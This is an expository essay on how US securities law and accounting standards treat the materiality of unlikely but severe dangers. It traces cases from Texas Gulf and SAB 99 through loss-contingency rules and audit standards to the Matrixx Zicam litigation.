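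But not knowing the odds is a poor reason to treat them as zero. Suppose an investor thinks that 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 are equally plausible. The average of the three is 1.85%, which makes the expected loss $185 million, more than three times the figure for the middle estimate. The high estimate accounts for most of the average, so uncertainty can make a danger more important to investors. The equal weights are a guess, though, and someone who thought 1 in 20 far-fetched would get a much lower answer.

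Waterman's more practical reply was that the insiders did not owe investors their "educated guesses or predictions". They had to disclose the basic facts, and outsiders could then work out the odds for themselves. Moore wanted to show how little the company could properly have said, so he sketched an announcement that the core appeared to have an excellent mineral content, but that "no body of commercial ore is known to exist on the property". Yet a company with a poorly understood danger could follow the same model. The valve company from the earlier example could report two false readings in 6,000 shutdowns and say that it does not know the cause, without estimating the chance of an explosion.

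However, an ore body is easier to investigate than a rare disaster. After the company resumed drilling, a few more holes settled within weeks whether the ore was there. Investors would learn little about a 1-in-200,000 chance of an explosion from another 6,000 shutdowns without one.

### Imagined harms and credible evidence

If a large magnitude can make up for a low probability, a big enough imagined harm could make almost anything material. Someone might claim that a product has a 1-in-10-million chance of doing $500 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million, the same as the shareholders' expected loss from the disaster in the table, and nobody can show that the probability is much lower, such as 1 in 10 billion. A company that had to disclose every such claim would produce the avalanche of trivia that worried the Court in *TSC*.

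The cap on shareholders' losses prevents this. They can lose at most $10 billion, so a 1-in-10-million chance of ruin costs them an expected $1,000, however severe the imagined disaster. Anyone who wants to remove the cap and count harm to the public therefore needs another way to exclude invented disasters.

The best candidate is a requirement of credible evidence. *Texas Gulf* refers to the "indicated" probability, and the evidence in that case was a remarkable drill core. Under *Basic*, courts likewise look for concrete signs of a merger, and two of the earlier decisions it cited treated a mere overture, or an offer to negotiate that the other side never acknowledged, as immaterial. Neither court made evidence a separate condition, but both started from something that had happened. On this interpretation, the requirement is met by the valve company's two false readings but not by a disaster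 that someone has only imagined.

Under this requirement, a company that never tests its product will have less evidence against it than one that tests thoroughly, and the first disaster of its kind may come without any near misses. Courts can reduce this problem by accepting indirect evidence. In *Texas Gulf*, witnesses testified that other mining companies' shares had risen substantially because a survey had found promising rock, or merely because their land lay close to a possible strike. By analogy, a failure in a competitor's similar product could be evidence about a company that has had no failures of its own.

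### Judgment instead of arithmetic

No court in these cases multiplied a probability by a loss. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted an advisory committee's warning to the SEC that materiality is a matter of judgment and that "it is not possible to translate this into a numerical formula". The expected losses in the table can therefore help check a judgment about materiality, but a company could not defend itself simply by showing that its expected loss was below some percentage.

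Courts have good reasons to weigh probability against magnitude rather than apply a formula. A formula would need a probability that nobody has, and it would have to treat a cautious pension fund and a bolder one alike. Weighing lets a judge or jury take account of risk aversion and weak evidence without putting a number on either. But it also makes the result hard for companies to predict. In *Texas Gulf*, the trial judge and the appeals court considered the same drill core and testimony but reached opposite conclusions about whether the drilling results were material.

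Hindsight can also affect a judgment more easily than it can affect a calculation. The trial judge had wanted a conservative test for that reason, and Moore accused the majority of deciding with "the wisdom of hindsight". Waterman answered that speculators are reasonable investors too, and that the insiders had bought before anyone knew how the drilling would turn out. Both points are fair, but the judges knew that the mine existed. If the next holes had contained no ore, the SEC would have had much less reason to sue, and the court might never have had to decide whether a core that didn't lead to a mine was material.

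## When small errors count: the qualitative factors of SAB 99

Courts have avoided reducing materiality to a formula, but by the 1990s many companies and auditors were using one. They treated an error of less than 5% as immaterial unless it involved something egregious, such as theft by senior managers. This rule of thumb saved time, but managers also knew from it how far they could distort the accounts before anyone objected.

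Some managers used that room deliberately, a practice called earnings management. Suppose a company with 100 million shares earns $99 million, or 99 cents a share, when analysts have forecast $1. If the managers record $1 million of next year's profit early, the company reports exactly $1. The error is about 1% of profit, but it hides that the company missed the analysts' forecast. In a September 1998 speech, the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, asked why companies worked so hard to create errors that supposedly didn't matter.

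The SEC's staff responded in August 1999 with Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (SAB 99). In the press release *Commission Staff Issues Accounting Bulletin Addressing the Concept of Materiality* (1999), the agency's chief accountant, Lynn Turner, called the bulletin "a needed reminder" that broke no new ground.

### A 4% overstatement

SAB 99 begins with a hypothetical company whose errors together overstate net income by 4% and earnings per share by 2 cents. No item in the accounts is wrong by more than 5%, so the managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial. The SEC staff respond that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

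The staff accepted 5% as a first step, which can support a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but they objected to stopping there. The same 2 cents could be very important at a company that would otherwise have missed its forecast by a penny, and unimportant at one that beat its forecast by 20 cents. The staff did not decide that the 4% error was material, and the example contains too little information to settle that.

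The staff cited the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, for support. In 1980 the FASB had declined to set general numerical thresholds, reasoning that only people who have all the facts can judge materiality. It did so despite a study showing that auditors' judgments of materiality were not uniform, so it was known that two competent auditors might disagree about the same error.

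### The nine factors

The staff listed nine considerations that may make a small error material, and added that there could be others. They can be grouped by what the error might reveal:

- The condition of the business. The error may hide a change in earnings or another trend, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or turn a loss into a profit or the reverse. It may also concern a part of the business that the company has identified as important.
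- The company's obligations. The error may affect whether the company complies with regulations, or with the conditions of its loans and other contracts.
- The managers' conduct. The error may increase their pay or help to conceal an unlawful transaction.
- The quality of the figure. An error may matter more in an item that accountants can measure precisely than in one they can only estimate, depending on how imprecise the estimate is.

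One error can involve several of these factors. If the managers in the earlier example receive bonuses when earnings reach $1 a share, their $1 million error both hides a missed forecast and raises their pay.

A small error can have a large effect if it hides that a company has broken a loan condition. Suppose a bank has lent a company $400 million on condition that its current assets, such as cash and inventory, stay at or above 1.5 times its short-term debts. The company has $298 million of current assets and $200 million of short-term debts. The ratio is 1.49, so the company has broken the condition and the bank may demand its money back. If the company overstates its inventory by $3 million, the ratio appears to be just over 1.5. The error is about 1% of current assets, but it conceals the bank's right to demand repayment of $400 million.

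The size of an error can thus be a poor guide to its importance, as with the two false readings at the valve company. But the bank's right to its money already exists, so we can see why the $3 million matters without estimating the odds of a future event. None of the nine factors concerns how likely or how severe a future harm would be.

The factors also require an accounting error. If the valve company recorded its $40,000 of site visits correctly, there is no misstatement to assess. If it disguised them as sales visits, the error would still be small, but it would concern the product that earns most of the profit, and it might hide a fault that safety rules require the company to report. An auditor who found the disguised visits would have good reason to ask what they were for.

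### Adding up errors and asking why they happened

The staff told companies and auditors to consider each error separately before combining it with others. Suppose a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $30 million. Its profit is correct, but investors will think it sells more than it does, so the accounts can still be materially misleading. The staff also told companies and auditors to be careful about using an error in an estimate to offset an error in an amount that can be measured precisely.

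After that, the company adds the errors together, because several immaterial errors can amount to a material one. Errors can also build up over time. If a company leaves out $2 million of costs every year, the error may be negligible in the first year but reach $10 million by the fifth.

The staff treated intent as evidence that an error is material, though intent does not make it material. Managers who falsify a figure presumably think that investors would care about the true one. The court reasoned similarly in *Texas Gulf*, where the insiders' purchases showed how important they thought the drill core was. By the same logic, if the valve company's managers had deleted the two log entries, the deletion would suggest that they considered the fault serious, but it would be weak evidence that they were right.

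Deliberate errors can be illegal even when they are immaterial. The 1934 Act requires public companies to keep records that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning enough detail to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs. The SEC staff thought it rarely reasonable to leave a known error in place if correcting it would take little money or time, but did not expect companies to spend heavily on fixing small mistakes. Congress also requires an auditor who discovers an illegal act to make sure the board's audit committee hears about it, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. This duty applies even if the effect on the accounts is immaterial.

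The staff gave share prices a smaller role than the Third Circuit does. If managers or auditors expect an error to move the price significantly, perhaps because similar news has done so before, they should count the expected move toward materiality. If they expect no such move, the error may still be material. This asymmetry suits dangers whose effect on the price would be too small to detect.

### Two footnotes that narrow the bulletin

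People who cite SAB 99 as authority for "qualitative materiality" often overlook its fifth footnote. In it, the staff explained that "qualitative" refers to the circumstances that help an investor evaluate entries in the financial statements. They expressly left open whether events can be material to investors for non-financial reasons. So anyone who argues that a dangerous AI system is material because it could kill people, regardless of its effect on the company's finances, needs another authority.

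The fourteenth footnote is more awkward for rare events because it quotes the FASB's view that the error people tolerate "may increase as the attainable degree of precision decreases". The FASB compared unpaid bills with possible losses from lawsuits, which are usually harder to estimate accurately. A $2 million error could be material for the bills but trivial for the lawsuits.

This is sensible for ordinary estimates, since an auditor can't demand more accuracy than the evidence allows. But the odds of a rare disaster are among the least precise figures a company could produce. In the earlier example of a $10 billion company, the expected loss from a disaster ranged from $5 million to $500 million depending on whose odds were used. If the tolerance for error grows with that range, a company could misstate the expected loss by hundreds of millions of dollars and call the error immaterial.

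The footnote concerns how far an estimate may differ from the right figure, and does not excuse a company from mentioning that a danger exists. As *Texas Gulf* suggests, the company can report the basic facts without estimating the odds. The staff also said they did not mean to change the existing rules on estimates. Still, the footnote gives a company an argument for treating a poorly understood danger more leniently than a well understood one.

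### What the courts made of it

Staff bulletins describe how the SEC's staff interpret the law when they review companies' filings. They are not SEC rules and do not carry the Commission's official approval. A judge can disregard a bulletin, but a company that does so may have to defend its decision to the SEC staff.

The bulletin gained influence through the Second Circuit's *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000). Citizens, a utility that boasted of more than fifty years of rising earnings, received fees for lending money to a Hungarian telephone business and guaranteeing its loans. Shareholders alleged that Citizens earned $10.1 million of these fees in 1995 but, to keep its record going, did not report them as income until the first half of 1996. The trial judge calculated that all the disputed fees in the 1996 accounts, about $22 million, came to 1.7% of that year's revenue. He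 ruled that they were immaterial as a matter of law and dismissed the case.

The appeals court reversed. It compared the fees with income instead of revenue, and looked at each reporting period and the whole year. The $6.9 million that Citizens had reported in the first quarter was 17.7% of that quarter's after-tax income. The shareholders also alleged that the fees had hidden a failure to meet analysts' forecasts and maintained the earnings trend, which are two of the staff's nine factors. The judges acknowledged that SAB 99 lacks the force of law but found it "persuasive guidance", because it was carefully reasoned and applied the approach of *Basic* to financial results.

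*Ganino* is a weaker precedent for small errors than its reputation suggests, because the error was no longer small once the court compared it with income. The case shows more clearly that a percentage depends on the denominator, which the company often chooses.

The court went further in the Second Circuit's *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P* (2011), which lawyers usually call *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, an investment firm, sold shares to the public in June 2007. Investors complained that its offering documents had not explained how trouble at two companies it had invested in might reduce its revenue:

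| | FGIC | Freescale |
|---|---|---|
| Business | Bond insurer | Chip maker |
| Trouble before the offering | Exposure to risky mortgages as defaults rose | Loss of an exclusive contract with Motorola, its largest customer |
| Blackstone's investment | $331 million | $3.1 billion |
| Share of all assets Blackstone managed | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Both investments were below 5%, and the trial judge dismissed the case. The appeals court revived it, relying on several of the staff's factors. Both companies belonged to Blackstone's private equity business, which Blackstone had presented as central to its brand, and Freescale made up 9.4% of that business's assets. The omissions also masked a likely change in earnings and increased the managers' pay. Blackstone argued that gains elsewhere could offset losses at the two companies, but the court held that such gains did not excuse it from disclosing a material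 problem.

*Litwin* is closer to the subject of rare dangers than *Ganino* because it concerned losses that had not yet happened. One followed in 2007, when a write-down of Blackstone's FGIC investment accounted for 69% of that year's fall in private equity revenue. But the losses were not remote possibilities when Blackstone sold its shares. Mortgage defaults were already rising, Freescale had already lost its contract, and the disclosure rule covered only trends that were reasonably likely to have a material effect. The ruling supports looking beyond the 5% threshold when a future loss is fairly likely, but it doesn't establish that a company must disclose a loss with a 1-in-200 chance of happening.

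The Second Circuit has rejected some such cases. *Securities Law — Materiality Requirement* (2012), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, discusses *Hutchison v. Deutsche Bank*, in which the court held in the same year that a company's failure to disclose impaired loans was immaterial as a matter of law. *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Suit on Materiality Grounds*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, describes a case involving Royal Bank of Scotland. The bank had said that raising new capital in 2008 was purely its board's decision, but the head of its regulator later testified that he had told the bank it had to do so. The court held, over one judge's dissent, that the investors had not adequately alleged that the bank's statements were material.

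### Whether it reached too far

Critics complained that the staff had replaced a usable rule with an unweighted list of factors, so that an honest manager could weigh them, reach a defensible answer and still face a lawsuit. Some also thought that courts had stretched the bulletin by applying its guidance on small accounting errors to omissions from a prospectus. Blackstone (2011) made a version of this complaint in asking the Supreme Court to review *Litwin*, arguing that the ruling would force companies to flood investors with unnecessary detail. The Second Circuit had already replied that a company must disclose a fact only if it is material and some rule requires its disclosure.

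There is good evidence on how strictly the SEC applies the bulletin. Acito, Burks and Johnson (2019), in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, started with 2,748 errors that US companies considered immaterial and so corrected without a formal restatement between 2009 and 2015. The SEC asked for an explanation in 116 cases, or 4.2%. The researchers read the 108 sets of letters that were fully public and recorded how each company defended its judgment.

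Many of these errors were far above 5%. Among the 76 companies that compared the error with earnings, the median company admitted misstating at least one period's earnings by 23.7%. Companies usually argued that earnings had been abnormally low in that period, which made the percentage look large. This can be a fair point, since a $1 million error is 100% of earnings at a company that made $1 million in a bad year. But when the researchers checked the claims against other periods, between 17% and 26% looked doubtful. They found no case in which the SEC had challenged one.

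Only 52% of the companies discussed all nine factors, and 10% discussed none. The factor companies most often skipped was whether the item could be measured precisely. The researchers suspected that some did so on purpose, because the answer often counts against the company. About 41% conceded that at least one factor pointed toward materiality but still concluded that the error was immaterial.

The SEC challenged 17 of the 108 explanations, asking only for more analysis in ten cases and openly disagreeing in seven. It eventually accepted the company's view in four of the seven, and only one company filed the formal warning that investors should no longer rely on its earlier accounts. The SEC was more likely to challenge companies that had conceded one of the factors, although with 17 challenges this is weak evidence. The pattern also suggests an unfortunate incentive to keep quiet, because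 conceding a factor may attract more questions.

The SEC tended to ask about large and complicated errors, so the typical error was probably smaller than those in the sample. Some companies may also have improved their reasoning after the SEC wrote to them. The sample excludes errors that nobody found or disclosed. Acito and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC may have had a good reason to hold back, since an advisory committee had warned in 2008 that too many small restatements confuse investors.

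Even so, the letters do not support the fear that SAB 99 made regulators intolerant of small mistakes. The staff had written SAB 99 to stop companies from dismissing errors just because they were small, but companies were using qualitative arguments to dismiss large ones. This is easy to do when the list of factors has no weights. If the valve company assessed its own fault under such a list, it could concede that the product was important, point out that nobody had been hurt and conclude that the fault was immaterial.

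### Its standing in 2026

The bulletin has lasted, and experts at a meeting of an SEC advisory committee saw no need to revise the guidance, though they thought people might need better training in applying it (Thomson Reuters, *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*, 2024). In December 2026 the PCAOB's staff used similar reasoning in guidance on errors that are "clearly trivial", a much lower level than "immaterial". *PCAOB issues guidance on auditors’ treatment of misstatements* (Jha, 2026) reports that an auditor may treat an error as clearly trivial even if it exceeds a minimum amount, after considering its size, nature and circumstances. Auditors can therefore also use qualitative factors to set an error aside.

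Bloomberg Law's *SEC Stresses Materiality in Corporate Income Tax Disclosures* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant told lawyers companies whose taxes exceed certain thresholds still need to share only material details. This fits the logic of SAB 99, since exceeding a percentage threshold doesn't prove a detail material any more than falling below one proves an error immaterial. But in 1999 the staff used that logic to make companies examine small items more closely, and the SEC is now using it to let them disclose less.

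In August, the SEC set up an enforcement unit for accounting and financial reporting fraud (Cohn, 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*). Meanwhile, restatements by US companies fell by 18% in 2025, according to Ideagen Audit Analytics data (Hood, 2026, *Financial restatements drop 18%*). Companies may be making fewer errors or judging more of them immaterial, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

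A larger change may come from Atkins's review of Regulation S-K. *SEC Chair Atkins Highlights Financial Materiality and Rule 14a-8 Reform* (Morrison, 2026) reports that he wants to center it on investors' financial returns. Thomson Reuters' *SEC’s Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* describes his support for a general materiality qualifier, which would let companies omit immaterial information even when a specific requirement calls for it. Suppose Regulation S-K required companies to report every failure of a safety system. With the qualifier, the valve company could still omit its two false readings if it judged them immaterial, and the SEC could not question that judgment unless it knew about the readings.

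## Unlikely but severe losses in accounts and audits

SAB 99 applies only when accounts contain an error, so whether it applies depends on what companies must put in their accounts. For possible disasters, the main US rule covers loss contingencies, which are possible losses that depend on a future event. A typical example is a lawsuit over a product the company has already sold. The FASB wrote the rule in 1975 as Statement No. 5 (FAS 5). Accountants now call it ASC 450-20, after its place in the FASB's codified standards.

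Under the rule, a company must class each possible loss as probable, reasonably possible or remote, as the law firm Hunton & Williams explains:

1. A loss is probable if it is likely. The company records it as an expense at once, provided it can reasonably estimate the amount. If it can estimate only a range, and no figure in the range is better than the others, it records the lowest, according to a law firm's memo, Cleary Gottlieb's *FASB Proposes Significant Expansion of Disclosure Requirements for Loss Contingencies* (2008).
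2. A loss is reasonably possible if it is more than remote but less than likely. The company records no expense, but it describes the loss in the notes to the accounts and either estimates the amount or states that it can't. It does the same for a probable loss that it can't estimate.
3. A loss is remote if the chance of it is slight. The company generally leaves it out. One exception is a promise to pay someone else's debt, which the company must disclose even if it will almost certainly never have to pay.

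Even "probable" has no numerical threshold, as The Tax Adviser points out, so two accountants could put the same chance in different classes.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces two lawsuits over products it sold last year. It has a 20% chance of losing the first, which would cost $100 million, and a 1% chance of losing the second, which would cost $8 billion. The expected losses are $20 million and $80 million. The company must describe the first lawsuit in its notes, but it can leave out the second, regardless of the possible loss, because most accountants would call a 1% chance remote. Under *Basic*, a judge would weigh the amount and the probability together and could easily find the second lawsuit more important.

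Many remote risks can also together make a loss likely. If a company faces 100 unrelated lawsuits, each with a 1% chance of costing $1 billion, it has a 63% chance of losing at least one. Accountants usually assess unrelated claims one at a time, so the company could leave all 100 out of the notes to its financial statements.

The company with the valve software has a further reason to leave a possible explosion out of its accounts. In the accounting firm KPMG's decision tree for the rule, the accountant considers whether the company may already have incurred a liability by the date of the accounts. No tank has burst, so there are no victims to compensate. A customer might unknowingly have a smaller claim over the false readings, but the company would generally have to disclose it only if the customer would probably bring it and had a reasonable chance of winning, according to Mondaq's *FASB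 Proposes Changes to Loss Contingencies Disclosure Requirements*.

Accounts mainly record what a company owns and owes, so it makes sense for them to leave out accidents that have not happened. A danger's absence from the accounts is therefore very weak evidence that the danger is immaterial to investors.

### The FASB's attempt to include remote losses

In June 2008 the FASB proposed that companies disclose some potential severe losses even if the likelihood of loss was remote. Investors had complained that they often learned the details of a lawsuit only when the company recorded a large loss on it, and that companies too readily claimed they could not estimate the amount. CFA Institute (2008), a professional association for investment analysts and fund managers, reported that in a 2007 survey its members rated the importance of information about litigation at 4.0 out of 5 and its quality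 at 3.1.

The draft would have required a company to disclose a possible loss, however unlikely, if the company expected the matter to be resolved within a year and the loss could have a "severe impact". The FASB defined this as a "significant financially disruptive effect on the normal functioning of an entity", a threshold above material but below catastrophic. The company would also have had to disclose the amount claimed or, if no amount was claimed, its best estimate of the most it could lose. The company in the example would therefore have had to disclose the $8 billion lawsuit if it expected a verdict within the year.

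The FASB received more than 225 comment letters, according to Hunton & Williams (2008). SIFMA (2008), a trade association for banks and securities firms, argued that the new figures would mislead investors because two cases about the same product can end very differently in different courts. Stock analysts it interviewed at its member firms wanted facts about a case's progress but saw no value in a company's guess at its maximum loss.

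SIFMA also expected the figures to hurt the companies that published them. A plaintiff could treat the published maximum as the starting point for settlement talks, or read it to a jury. Auditors checking the estimates would ask to see lawyers' confidential assessments, and a company that shared them might lose its right to keep them from its opponents.

SIFMA cited Marsh & McLennan as an example of how hard such predictions are. The company paid $850 million to settle regulatory charges in New York, and shareholders sued, alleging that it had not warned them of possible penalties or set money aside. The court dismissed these claims because, on the facts alleged, Marsh could not have judged the likelihood or size of the loss before settlement talks began. The case is therefore a good argument against forcing companies to publish odds and maximum losses. But Marsh had disclosed the investigation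 when it happened, so the case is a poor argument against making companies report the basic facts.

Cleary Gottlieb warned that by disclosing a claim nobody had made yet, a company could alert people who did not know they could sue, perhaps just before their deadline for doing so. The firm also called the draft a "radical departure" from the usual approach to materiality, in which probability and magnitude both count. The firm was right that the draft set no minimum probability for a severe loss. But the existing rule departs just as far from *Basic* in the other direction, because a company can leave out a sufficiently unlikely loss whatever its size.

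The CFA Institute supported disclosing remote losses so that investors could decide for themselves whether to take them into account. It warned that companies given a choice would not disclose them. A lawyer for the Investor Environmental Health Network, an investors' group, thought the draft too narrow. On the blog Corporate Disclosure Alert (2008), the lawyer wanted companies to disclose every severe loss regardless of timing, and suggested that they describe in words those more than a year away. The one-year limit was a serious gap for disasters because a danger of explosion, unlike a verdict, has no approximate date and can last for decades without ever being due for resolution within the next 12 months.

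In September 2008 the FASB agreed to reconsider, as Gibson Dunn (2008) reported. Its second draft, in July 2010, still covered remote losses that could have a severe impact, but only if someone had already made a claim. The draft drew over 300 more letters, according to Above the Law's *Inside Straight* (2011). The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, objected that deciding which claims were frivolous would be "highly judgmental", as the Journal of Accountancy reported.

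In July 2012 the FASB voted 5–2 to drop the project, according to Cahill's *FASB Votes to Remove the Loss Contingencies Disclosure Project from its Agenda* (2012). The board's staff had reported "overwhelming opposition" to both drafts, as Reed Smith (2012) noted. According to Deloitte's *Disclosure of Certain Loss Contingencies* (2012), the board dropped the project because disclosures had improved as the SEC paid more attention to compliance with the existing rule, and because a separate FASB project would deal with disclosure in general.

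Stricter enforcement is a reasonable answer to late disclosure. According to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*, the SEC's staff has often challenged companies that recorded a material loss without mentioning it in earlier filings. But enforcement cannot make companies disclose remote losses in the notes, because companies that omit them are already complying with the rule.

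Most of the objections were specific to lawsuits, in which an opponent can profit from the company's estimates. They are weaker against disclosing a technical fault, which the valve company could describe without revealing its lawyers' advice. Disclosure would still carry a legal risk, because after an explosion the victims' lawyers could use the note to prove that the company knew about the fault.

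### Control faults that have caused no error

When auditors examine a company's controls, they are more willing to act on a misstatement that has not happened. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, they judge whether a fault is a material weakness by considering whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and how large that misstatement could be. They do not have to express the possibility as a percentage.

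Suppose one employee can record sales without anyone checking that customers received the goods. The company records $300 million of sales a year, and its auditor has set materiality at $10 million. The auditor tests a sample of sales and finds they are all genuine. The missing check can still be a material weakness, because the employee could invent $10 million of sales without anyone noticing. Under AS 2201, auditors can't infer that a control works just because they have found no errors, so they have to test the control directly.

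Another control can make up for the missing one if it is precise enough. Suppose a manager compares sales with deliveries every month but would notice only gaps of $2 million or more. The employee could still invent nearly $24 million of sales over a year. If the manager would notice a gap of $500,000, that amount would fall to at most about $6 million, and the fault would probably no longer be a material weakness.

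An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue an adverse opinion, a published conclusion that the company's controls are not effective, even if every figure in the accounts is right. Several lesser faults affecting the same account can together amount to a material weakness. Some findings, such as fraud by senior managers, indicate a material weakness regardless of the amount involved.

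This is the closest that financial auditing comes to grading a near miss by how bad it could have been. However, the standard uses the FAS 5 definition of "reasonable possibility", which covers only events that are probable or reasonably possible. If the auditor considers there to be only a remote chance that the controls will miss an error, the fault in them is not a material weakness, however large the error could be.

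Before 2007, this threshold required auditors to consider whether the likelihood of a misstatement was "more than remote", which under FAS 5 means the same as "at least reasonably possible". According to Cleary Gottlieb, the PCAOB changed the wording after it found that some auditors and companies were applying the phrase to much less likely misstatements than it had intended. Auditors who share a definition can therefore still disagree widely about unlikely events when the scale is purely verbal.

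AS 2201 does not cover the valve fault itself, because the fault affects a product and not the accounts. But if the company has no procedure for passing engineers' fault reports to the people who prepare the accounts, those people could leave out a loss that the rules require them to record or disclose. The missing procedure would be a control deficiency, and it could be a material weakness if the auditor thought a large omission reasonably possible.

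Auditors may miss many faults that have not yet caused an error, since these are presumably harder to notice than faults that have. Calvin (2017), in a Duke University thesis, cites earlier research suggesting that auditors fail to discover most material weaknesses.

### Errors that the auditor has found

Auditors use a different standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, for misstatements that they find and the company does not correct. They list these errors, except the clearly trivial ones, and judge whether they are material separately or together. An appendix gives 16 qualitative factors, which overlap with the nine in SAB 99. A few concern the future, such as whether a small error will build up over several years.

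The standard gives the example of an illegal payment of an immaterial amount, which could be material if there is a reasonable possibility that it will lead to a material liability or loss of revenue. For instance, a company might pay a $50,000 bribe to win a contract worth $80 million a year, and lose the contract if the bribe is discovered. The auditor should then consider the $80 million as well as the $50,000. But if the chance of losing the contract were 1 in 200, the example would not apply, because "reasonable possibility" has the same meaning here as in the rule on loss contingencies. The bribe might still be material for another reason, such as what it suggests about the managers.

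If an employee can invent sales but has not done so, the auditor has no error to evaluate under AS 2810 but may have to report a material weakness under AS 2201. Once the auditor finds an invented sale, the auditor may not assume under AS 2810 that it is an isolated case and must consider what it implies about the risk of other errors.

AS 2810 is fairly lenient about uncertain estimates. If the evidence supports a range of reasonable estimates, the auditor measures an error from the nearest end of that range. For example, if reasonable estimates of a loss run from $20 million to $80 million, a company that records $15 million has made a $5 million error, and one that records $20 million has ordinarily made no error. Like the tolerance for imprecise figures that SAB 99 quotes, this rule makes it harder to fault a company's figure for a rare disaster. As a partial safeguard, if managers' estimates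 are individually reasonable but consistently favor the company, the auditor must consider whether the managers are biased.

### The international standards

Many countries outside the United States use standards issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB's rule on uncertain liabilities, IAS 37, also did not require companies to disclose remote losses, however severe. Cleary Gottlieb pointed this out when it criticized the FASB's 2008 draft.

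Without changing that rule, the IASB has since encouraged companies to say more about uncertainty. Investors and others had told it that companies discussed climate risks at length elsewhere but barely mentioned them in their accounts. The board suspected that some companies were judging materiality by amounts alone. IASB's *Disclosures about Uncertainties in the Financial Statements* (2025) gives worked examples, mostly about climate, though the board says the same principles apply to other uncertainties.

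In one IASB example, a manufacturer will have to dismantle its plants and clean up the sites when they close. The costs will be high but are so far off that they hardly affect today's accounts. Suppose the work will cost $1 billion in 80 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the company would record only about $20 million now. If new regulations forced it to close the plants in 10 years, it would record about $614 million. The IASB concludes that information about these obligations is material even though the amount recorded for them is not, because the costs are high, the risk of early closure is significant and growing, and the company's industry and legal environment make investors more likely to care.

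This reasoning is much closer to *Basic* than ASC 450-20 is, because the company considers the size of the loss and the risk together. But it does not extend to remote disasters. The manufacturer already has the obligation, and the main uncertainty is when it will have to pay.

In another example, a manufacturer publishes a detailed plan to cut its emissions, but the plan does not affect any figure in its accounts. The IASB concludes that the company should explain why, because readers might otherwise suspect that some of its assets are worth less than it claims. A service company with low emissions and little exposure to climate policy does not need to give such an explanation. By analogy, a company that warned investors in other documents about a ruinous product failure might need to explain in its accounts why it had set no money aside for it.

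The examples also avoid the problem with the FASB's one-year limit. Under a separate standard, IAS 8, companies must disclose assumptions that carry a significant risk of a material change to the accounts within the next year. The IASB explains that these can include assumptions about events many years away, because new information might force the company to revise them much sooner.

Many commenters on the drafts feared pages of boilerplate, and some thought the focus on climate implied a lower threshold for climate risks than for others. The IASB replied that companies need to disclose only material information and should judge climate risks like any others. It also reiterated that accounts are meant primarily for investors, lenders and other creditors. The examples have limited legal force. They accompany the standards but are not part of them, so the European Union does not endorse them,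 according to Germany's accounting standards committee (DRSC, 2025).

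## Matrixx: adverse event reports without statistical significance

Accounting rules let a company leave out many dangers because the chance of a loss looks slight. But sometimes a few customers report an injury, millions of others report nothing, and nobody knows whether the product was to blame. In *Matrixx* (2011), a case about a cold remedy, the Supreme Court considered whether such reports can be material.

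### A dozen reports among millions of sales

Matrixx Initiatives sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a nasal spray and gel whose active ingredient was zinc gluconate. By the investors' account, which the Supreme Court had to assume was true, Zicam brought in about 70% of the company's sales. They alleged that the company first heard of a possible problem in 1999, when Alan Hirsch, the neurological director of a smell and taste foundation, called its customer service line about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell (anosmia). Hirsch said that earlier studies had found problems with using zinc in the nose, and that at least one of his patients had not had a cold when using Zicam.

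In September 2002 Matrixx's head of research, Timothy Clarot, called Miriam Linschoten, a University of Colorado researcher who was treating a Zicam user with the same complaint. Clarot told her that other customers had complained too. Linschoten sent him summaries of studies linking a related compound, zinc sulfate, to loss of smell. Clarot said Matrixx had done no studies of its own but had hired a consultant to review the product. He later asked Linschoten to help with animal studies the company was planning, but she declined because her research was on humans.

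A year later Linschoten's colleague Bruce Jafek had seen ten patients who had anosmia after using Zicam. The two planned a poster for a medical conference, titled "Zicam Induced Anosmia". It described a 55-year-old man who felt severe burning in his nose and immediately lost his sense of smell. Clarot wrote to Jafek that he did not have permission to use the names of Matrixx or its products, and Jafek took Zicam's name off the poster.

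Counts vary, but by then the company knew of between 12 and 23 cases. It had sold millions of Zicam products over four years.

### Forecasts, denials and the share price

In October 2003, after the conference, Matrixx told investors it was "poised for growth" and expected revenue to rise by more than 50%. It raised the forecast to 80% in January. Two users had sued on October 14 over their loss of smell. Marcie Brecher (2012), in a University of Maryland law journal note on the case, recounts that the company's officers denied there was any litigation when asked about it on an earnings call. Matrixx received the first lawsuit the same day and apparently never corrected the answer. In its November SEC filing, Matrixx warned that product liability claims could hurt the business but didn't mention that it already faced one.

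On January 30, 2004, Dow Jones reported that the FDA was looking into complaints about Zicam, and Matrixx's shares fell from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx replied that the claims were "completely unfounded and misleading" and that two clinical trials had established that zinc gluconate was safe. By February 3 the price was back at $13.40. On February 6 the television program *Good Morning America* broadcast the allegations, and the shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94, or almost 24%.

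The rebound suggests that investors cared about Zicam's safety and believed the denial. The size of the second fall is harder to interpret. In the transcript of the oral argument, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc., et al. v. James Siracusano, et al* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2011), the company's lawyer, Jonathan Hacker, pointed out that the market was reacting to Jafek declaring on national television that Zicam caused anosmia. The reports Matrixx had known about were less alarming than that. This is a fair objection to using the 24% as a measure of what the reports were worth to investors, but it is a weaker defense of Matrixx, because the company had stopped Jafek from naming its product five months earlier.

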